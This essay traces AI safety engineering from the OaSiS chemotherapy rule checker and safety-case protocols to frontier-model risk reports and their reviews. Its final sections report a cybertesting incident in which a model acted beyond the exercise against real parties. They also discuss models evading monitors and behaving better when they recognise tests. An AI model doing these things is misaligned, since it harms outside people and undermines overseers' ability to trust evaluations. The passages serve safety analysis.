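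Suppose the laboratory reports that only gentamicin will work against this infection. The last of the five facts no longer holds, so the constraint doesn't fire and gentamicin goes into the plan. This is medically defensible, since the infection could kill the patient, but the patient will then face the risk the rule describes. None of the four rules, as written, would warn the doctor that the two drugs are dangerous together, though the preventive rule might suggest a protective measure if someone has entered one.

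A gap in the knowledge base has the same effect. If nobody has recorded an alternative to gentamicin, Prolog can't prove that the drug is avoidable, and the program behaves as if no alternative existed. So an omission makes the check more permissive, when a safety rule should err on the side of caution. One repair would be to warn whenever the other five conditions hold, and to reject the drug only when all six do.

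This constraint also applies only to changes that the user suggests. Hammond and colleagues describe the rules on aggravated effects and reduced efficacy as checks on the clinician's amendments. ELEKTRA's safety bag, by contrast, checks the machine's commands. If someone had encoded a protocol wrongly and OaSiS itself recommended the dangerous combination, this constraint wouldn't flag it.

### Safe, authorised and obligatory

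The constraint above does not account for time. Doctors should avoid gentamicin during cisplatin treatment and immediately afterwards, but the constraint checks only whether cisplatin is somewhere in the plan. One bone cancer trial that Hammond and colleagues illustrate collects data over 44 weeks. In a plan that long, the constraint could flag gentamicin long after the last dose of cisplatin.

The team had written the first version in extended Horn clauses, which are essentially if-then statements with a single conclusion. Apart from their trouble with time, these didn't capture obligation, permission or authorisation, and protocols refer to all three frequently. So the team began experimenting with a modal logic, which adds operators that qualify a statement. Subrata Das and Fox had presented a logic for reasoning about safety at a conference in Granada in November 1993. The operators in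 the OaSiS work include these, where *a* and *b* are actions:

- [SAFE]*a*: *a* is safe.
- [AUTH]*a*: someone has authorised *a*.
- [OBLG]*a*: *a* is obligatory.
- [PREF](*a*, *b*): *a* is preferable to *b*.
- [t1, t2]*a*: *a* happens between times t1 and t2.

With these operators, a designer could represent the gentamicin case more accurately than with the Horn-clause constraint, which can only report a violation or report nothing. If *g* is the action of giving gentamicin, then ¬[SAFE]*g* ∧ [AUTH]*g* records that the drug isn't safe for this patient but that someone has authorised it anyway.

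The logic interprets these statements using possible worlds. Each world is a state of affairs, and an action leads from the present world to another, so the logic can describe a patient whose condition keeps changing. Classical logic can't properly describe such updates. The team could translate sentences about time, safety, recommendation and authorisation into first-order logic and reason with them there, but in general they couldn't do this for sentences about obligation and preference.

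Some protocol instructions still didn't fit. One protocol forbids doctors to use a high level of bilirubin in the blood, a possible sign of liver trouble, as a reason to reduce the dose of etoposide. The instruction rules out that reason without forbidding the reduction itself. Fox's method of storing arguments with their grounds looks well suited to such an instruction, but Hammond and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how best to handle it.

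An operator for "safe" also does not specify what makes an action safe. John Bell, who co-wrote the 1994 RED paper, later worked on this question with Huang. Their *Safety Logics* (1998) analyses absolute safety first and then "normal" safety, which depends on actions ending as they normally do. Chemotherapy could at best be safe in the weaker sense. In 2014 Fox still thought that nobody was clear what being safe means, "at least not in computational terms".

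### Hazards that nobody has described

A later European project planned to reuse the OaSiS rules in another system for cancer protocols. Its summary on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes them as a technique for dealing with unforeseeable hazards. That is partly right. The knowledge base can hold each drug's effect on the kidneys separately, so the rule can catch the combination of gentamicin and cisplatin even if nobody has thought about it. With 50 drugs, the program can check all 1,225 possible pairs for shared effects, and it may well find a dangerous pair that no author had considered.

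The rule on reduced efficacy gives much less of this benefit, because someone has to enter a fact about a specific pair of drugs, such as that aspirin weakens interferon. No rule can respond to an effect that nobody has entered. The team had a related rule about the order of treatments, which covers taxol and cisplatin, but the fact it needed wasn't available in 1990. Fox and colleagues had traced consequential safety to gaps in medical knowledge. The rules draw on that same knowledge, and they make better use of what medicine already knows about hazards.

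It is hard to say whether they did so in practice. In 1994 Hammond and colleagues wrote that OaSiS would shortly undergo a preliminary evaluation in an oncology clinic, but no results seem to have been published. Hammond, Sergot and Wyatt (1996) still called it a prototype in *Safety reasoning in medical decision support*. By then they were reusing its safety knowledge to generate safety clauses for new trial protocols. They mention reports that computer support improves compliance with protocols and the completeness of trial data, but neither is a measure of harm to patients.

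A fairly easy test would have been to run the rules on past changes to treatment plans. This would have shown how many harmful changes the rules stopped and how many reasonable ones they blocked.

### The case for keeping AI out

Many safety engineers would have told Fox not to use an expert system. In October 2000, after a debate on a mailing list for specialists in safety-critical systems, Harper reported their advice in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*. They advised anyone facing a demand for AI in such a system to redesign the system without it. If the customer wouldn't allow that, the engineer should isolate the AI or interlock it with conventional components, using an ordinary hazard analysis. If that was also impossible, the engineer should withdraw from the project. One participant, Peter Ladkin, argued that professional codes of conduct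 oblige engineers to say so when a customer asks for something beyond the state of the art.

Harper's reasons overlap with Fox's. Harper argued that formal methods show developers how to define a system but offer little help in deciding which system to define. Engineers can use them to produce an error-free design from a specification of safe behaviour, but formal methods alone can't establish that an error-free design will behave safely. This is close to the distinction between intrinsic and consequential safety, though Harper and the engineers on the list drew a more cautious practical conclusion from it.

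Fox could reasonably answer the advice to remove the AI by pointing out that doctors without OaSiS would still have to prescribe toxic drugs from up to 2,000 pages of protocols, and that people make mistakes with those too. The program only advises, and Fox had asked since 1990 for systems whose reasons a skilled supervisor could inspect and overrule. But this answer depends on doctors making fewer dangerous mistakes with the program than without it, which nobody had shown for OaSiS.

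The two sides disagree less about interlocks than they seem to. Some limits can be enforced without AI. For example, a protocol for testicular cancer sets the dose of vincristine at 1.4 mg per square metre of body surface, up to a maximum of 2 mg. For a patient with a surface of 1.8 square metres, the formula gives 2.52 mg, and a line of ordinary code can cut that to 2 mg. Checking gentamicin is harder because the result depends on the other drugs in the plan, their effects and the available alternatives. A conventional interlock could use a fixed list of forbidden drug pairs, which is easy to inspect but has to be extended for every new drug. An interlock that derived the pairs instead would be much like OaSiS.

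ELEKTRA gives some support for using an expert system as the checker, as long as it can only veto what a separately designed channel proposes. If the safety bag lacks a rule, the railway is no worse off than it would be without the safety bag. The same is true of the OaSiS constraints as long as doctors keep checking for dangerous combinations themselves. If they come to rely on the program for this, a missing fact about gentamicin could injure a patient whom a doctor working alone would have protected.

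## Later practice and present methods of assuring AI

In July 2000 Fox and Subrata Das published *Safe and Sound*, a book that brought together their group's work on AI in hazardous settings. The first part covers medicine and the programming language PROforma, the second covers safety, and the third sets out the formal logic. In a mailing-list notice titled *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems*, Fox (2001) explained that the book relied on logic because the group was writing software for real cancer patients and wanted design tools with a formal basis strong enough to offer "some guarantees of quality and integrity".

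PROforma describes care using four types of task. In a course of chemotherapy, an enquiry could be a request for today's blood count, a decision could be whether to give a full dose, reduce it or wait a week, and an action could be an instruction for the nurse to start the infusion. A plan puts such tasks in order and can include conditions for abandoning the treatment. Decisions work much as they did in the Oxford System of Medicine.

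In *The CREDO stack*, Fox reports that general practitioners in New Zealand used the language for common conditions such as childhood asthma, and that it ran a symptom checker for the NHS. A breast cancer program recommended best practice significantly more often than specialist teams did on their own. According to Fox, every trial so far had shown a measurable benefit to clinical decisions. Better decisions should reduce injuries, but a trial of ordinary size can easily miss an occasional dangerous recommendation.

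The safety work had less success. A PROforma author can write safety limits into a particular plan, whereas the OaSiS rules named no drug and could apply to any plan. Fox's review divides the whole programme into six layers, from laboratory psychology to web deployment, and none is specifically about safety.

### A protocol for decision support

Fox later examined the legal side of safety with Richard Thomson, a colleague at Cancer Research UK (formerly the Imperial Cancer Research Fund). In *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, first presented at a 2002 conference, Fox and Thomson (2003) asked who would be liable if a program's bad advice injured a patient. They found no case law. With help from risk managers and a legal opinion, they concluded that courts would almost certainly hold that suppliers owe a duty of care to patients and to clinicians who use the program in good faith. Many suppliers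 relied on disclaimers, which would give them little protection. A supplier's best defence would be to show that it had followed accepted good practice, but none existed, so Fox and Thomson proposed some.

They didn't want to impose every known precaution on every program, because the cost would deter people from building useful ones. Instead they borrowed a principle from the power and aerospace industries, that developers must reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". A short hazard and operability study at the start of a project assigns the program to one of four levels, which Fox and Thomson offered as tentative:

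| Risk level | What could go wrong | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Following the advice could cause significant, avoidable harm | Recommending a drug that is contraindicated for the patient |
| 2 | The advice is harmless, but the program may overlook something that needs attention | A separate condition the patient already has |
| 3 | The program neither creates nor misses a hazard, but may fail to anticipate a problem | Not telling other staff what has been done |
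| 4 | No identifiable effect on illness or death | None given |

Suppose a program advises general practitioners on antibiotics, and it could recommend amoxicillin to a patient with a severe penicillin allergy. Amoxicillin is a penicillin, so it is contraindicated and the program belongs at level 1. The developers then have to run a safety life-cycle separate from their ordinary quality control. For this hazard it might go as follows:

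1. **Full hazard analysis.** The team works out how the bad advice could arise. The allergy field might be blank, or the record might mention a reaction to a brand name that the knowledge base doesn't recognise as a penicillin.
2. **Design.** Each hazard creates an obligation that the design has to discharge. Here the program could refuse to recommend any penicillin until someone has answered the allergy question.
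3. **Testing.** The team runs cases aimed at this obligation, such as the same allergy recorded under every brand name, in addition to the usual tests.
4. **Safety case.** The team writes down the hazards, the design changes and the arguments that those changes are necessary or sufficient. This document is a safety case, an argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

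Fox and Thomson wanted users to be able to read a summary of the safety case inside the program and to get the whole document on request. They also suggested restricting access to qualified users, keeping "black box" records of each decision, and including a statement of safety policy in employment contracts.

The protocol has some weak points. It applies the same safety life-cycle to levels 1 to 3, so having four levels adds little beyond separating level 4 from the rest. Treating the first three alike is probably right, since a program that overlooks a tumour would be at level 2 and could kill as surely as one that recommends the wrong drug. A program's level also depends on a brief initial analysis, and if the team overlooks a hazard then, the program may be placed at level 4 and never get the full analysis.

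The "guardian" functions described by Fox and Thomson are the part of the protocol most like OaSiS. A guardian monitors the program in use for possible adverse events and can intervene if a decision looks inappropriate or nobody has acted on a hazard. Guardians are optional even at level 1. Fox and Thomson would also build them into the application itself, which means that, unlike ELEKTRA's safety bag, they could share the application's faults.

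### Who has a duty of care

It is hard to know how much of this developers adopted. In 2000 Robertson and Fox wrote a working paper, *Industrial Use of Safety-Related Expert Systems*. A later study for the British Health and Safety Executive, *Evaluation into the success of occupational health and safety regulators*, examined six expert systems for workplace health and safety. It concluded that information on their use was limited and that no robust evaluation evidence existed.

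In the 2014 interview with Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of very advanced AI, Fox said that active safety management had not gained the "traction" it needed in commercial products. He had assumed that AI developers would accept a duty of care as drug companies do, and now called this naïve. Developers of commercial tools built on the research had concentrated on winning and keeping customers. Fox thought that proving an AI system safe, like proving a drug safe, is expensive and may reveal that it doesn't work very well. He concluded that the AI business would probably need regulation much like the pharmaceutical industry's, and that researchers would be wise to help design it.

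This is the judgement of one developer, though one with decades of experience in the field. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because software, unlike a drug, changes after approval.

Two present rules for medical software partly meet Fox's proposals, though neither specifically requires a guardian. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software must be intended to let health professionals review the basis of its recommendations for themselves, which is close to the accountability Fox had asked for since 1990. A program that lists its arguments meets this condition more easily than one that produces only a score. In England, the NHS standard DCB0129 introduced something like the Fox and Thomson protocol. It requires makers of health software to keep a hazard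 log, write a clinical safety case and name a clinician responsible for the safety work.

Fox was less confident about AI with general abilities. He thought hazard studies and formal specification would probably be enough for a simple domestic robot. But a general system would face hazards that its designers couldn't anticipate, and he thought guaranteeing its safety might be impossible even in principle. He offered no proof of this, but a hazard analysis can only include hazards that somebody has thought of. Regulation can still be useful without guarantees, as it is for drugs, where regulators approve medicines with known side effects when the evidence shows that the benefits outweigh the risks.

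### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification was difficult and costly, and few people had the skills for it, so Fox and Thomson did not demand it for every program. AI is now removing these obstacles. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which the company's model, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

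The project started with a collection of fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project turned 239 of them into statements that the program will exit normally on every possible input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. The work took a few weeks, and Claude patched the bugs that turned up.

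These proofs, written by an AI model, are about ordinary software. Nobody has proved anything comparable about Claude itself. The proofs hold only for a single-threaded program on a model of one type of processor running Linux, and they don't rule out other bugs. If the antibiotic program had such a proof, no patient record under 64 megabytes could crash it, but it could still recommend amoxicillin to a patient with a penicillin allergy.

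A proof based on a richer specification can establish more. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved that the software library behind the Signal messaging service has key security properties, including that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. Their AI agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof. A proof checker can verify all of these, but they rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that it can't verify. If those lines are wrong, the messages may be insecure even if the theorem is true. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, a post for a company that sells formal verification, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing the right specification and assumptions.

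This fits Fox's distinction between intrinsic and consequential safety well. Cryptographers can define secrecy mathematically, so a proof about Signal covers much of what users care about. The antibiotic program's advice must not harm the patient, but nobody can define that requirement completely because it depends on pharmacology that nobody fully knows. Proofs that are easy to produce put intrinsic safety within reach of many more developers, but they do much less for consequential safety.

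### Safety cases for frontier models

Companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to write documents much like the safety cases that Fox and Thomson wanted. In 2025 Anthropic argued that two of its Claude models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, set out the argument and assessed it claim by claim in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

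Anthropic listed nine ways a disaster could happen, such as a model hiding back doors in code or corrupting the training data of future models. Its case rested on three general claims: that the main model, Opus 4, was unreliable on complex tasks longer than tens of minutes, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR rated the evidence and the reasoning for each claim. It accepted the first, but objected that how easily the model can be tricked into misbehaving is almost no evidence of how capable it is. On the second, METR pointed out that a model might act on a bad motive without writing it in its visible reasoning.

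METR still agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of its review had raised six significant issues, and the final version raised three, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response. A reviewer given only a test score could not have objected to one step of the argument and then checked whether the conclusion still held. Fox and Thomson had asked for the arguments behind a design so that outsiders could check it in this way.

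Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a longer argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The seventh of the argument's eight claims is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the list of dangers has no serious gaps. Every hazard analysis, including the one for the antibiotic program, depends on an assumption of this kind, and Anthropic at least states it explicitly, so critics can challenge it.

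METR's October review of this argument was less favourable. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An argument from limited capabilities gets weaker with every new model. METR (2026) had also judged in May that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research and development was very low. In November, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning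 threshold.

The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing from the review. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Under the Fox and Thomson protocol, any user could have asked to see the detailed safety case. Some details could help people misuse a model, which gives Anthropic a reason to withhold them that a maker of antibiotic software wouldn't have.

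There is also still no agreed standard for such a case to meet. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that outsiders could cleanly verify. In 2003, Fox and Thomson similarly found no accepted standards for decision support.

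None of this shows that Fox influenced METR or Anthropic. Safety cases were already standard in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, and AI companies could have borrowed the idea from there, as Fox borrowed hazard analysis. The 2014 interview shows that people in the newer field of AI safety knew of Fox's work, but not that they built on it.

### Rules and learned behaviour

Language models differ from expert systems in what developers can inspect. If OaSiS had allowed a dangerous drug, its developers could have traced the failure to a missing fact or a badly written rule and fixed it. A language model learns its behaviour from data and stores it across billions of numbers, so developers can't find and correct a line about gentamicin.

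Fox worried about hazards from gaps in a program's knowledge, as with taxol and cisplatin in 1990, but a trained model can identify an action as harmful and take it anyway. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The testers had left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use.

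The institute later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although when the researchers asked it separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. People can argue about whether "goal" is the right word for what training had produced in the model, but the model was not missing a fact that a knowledge engineer in Fox's laboratory could have added.

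Guardian functions have a clear counterpart in present AI assurance. Anthropic's August report describes monitoring for bad behaviour after the event and measures that block some actions before they take effect, the same division Fox and Thomson made between flagging a problem and intervening. Unlike railway equipment checked by a safety bag, a capable model with the wrong aims might try to evade its monitors, so developers have to show that the monitors work even when it does.

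Robertson recognized part of this difficulty in 1997. Traditional safety engineering aims to understand precisely how a system can behave, but Robertson wrote that developers who use neural networks need statistical arguments for safety, in particular an estimate of how well the network performs on inputs outside its training data.

Such arguments need a lot of data. If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent tests, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. Had Mythos 5 behaved well in all 43 runs, that limit would still have been about 7%. To bring it down to one failure in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. In the limitations of its August report, Anthropic says that models may recognise tests more often than it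 believes. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, even 30,000 runs without a failure could lead testers to underestimate its failure rate in real use.
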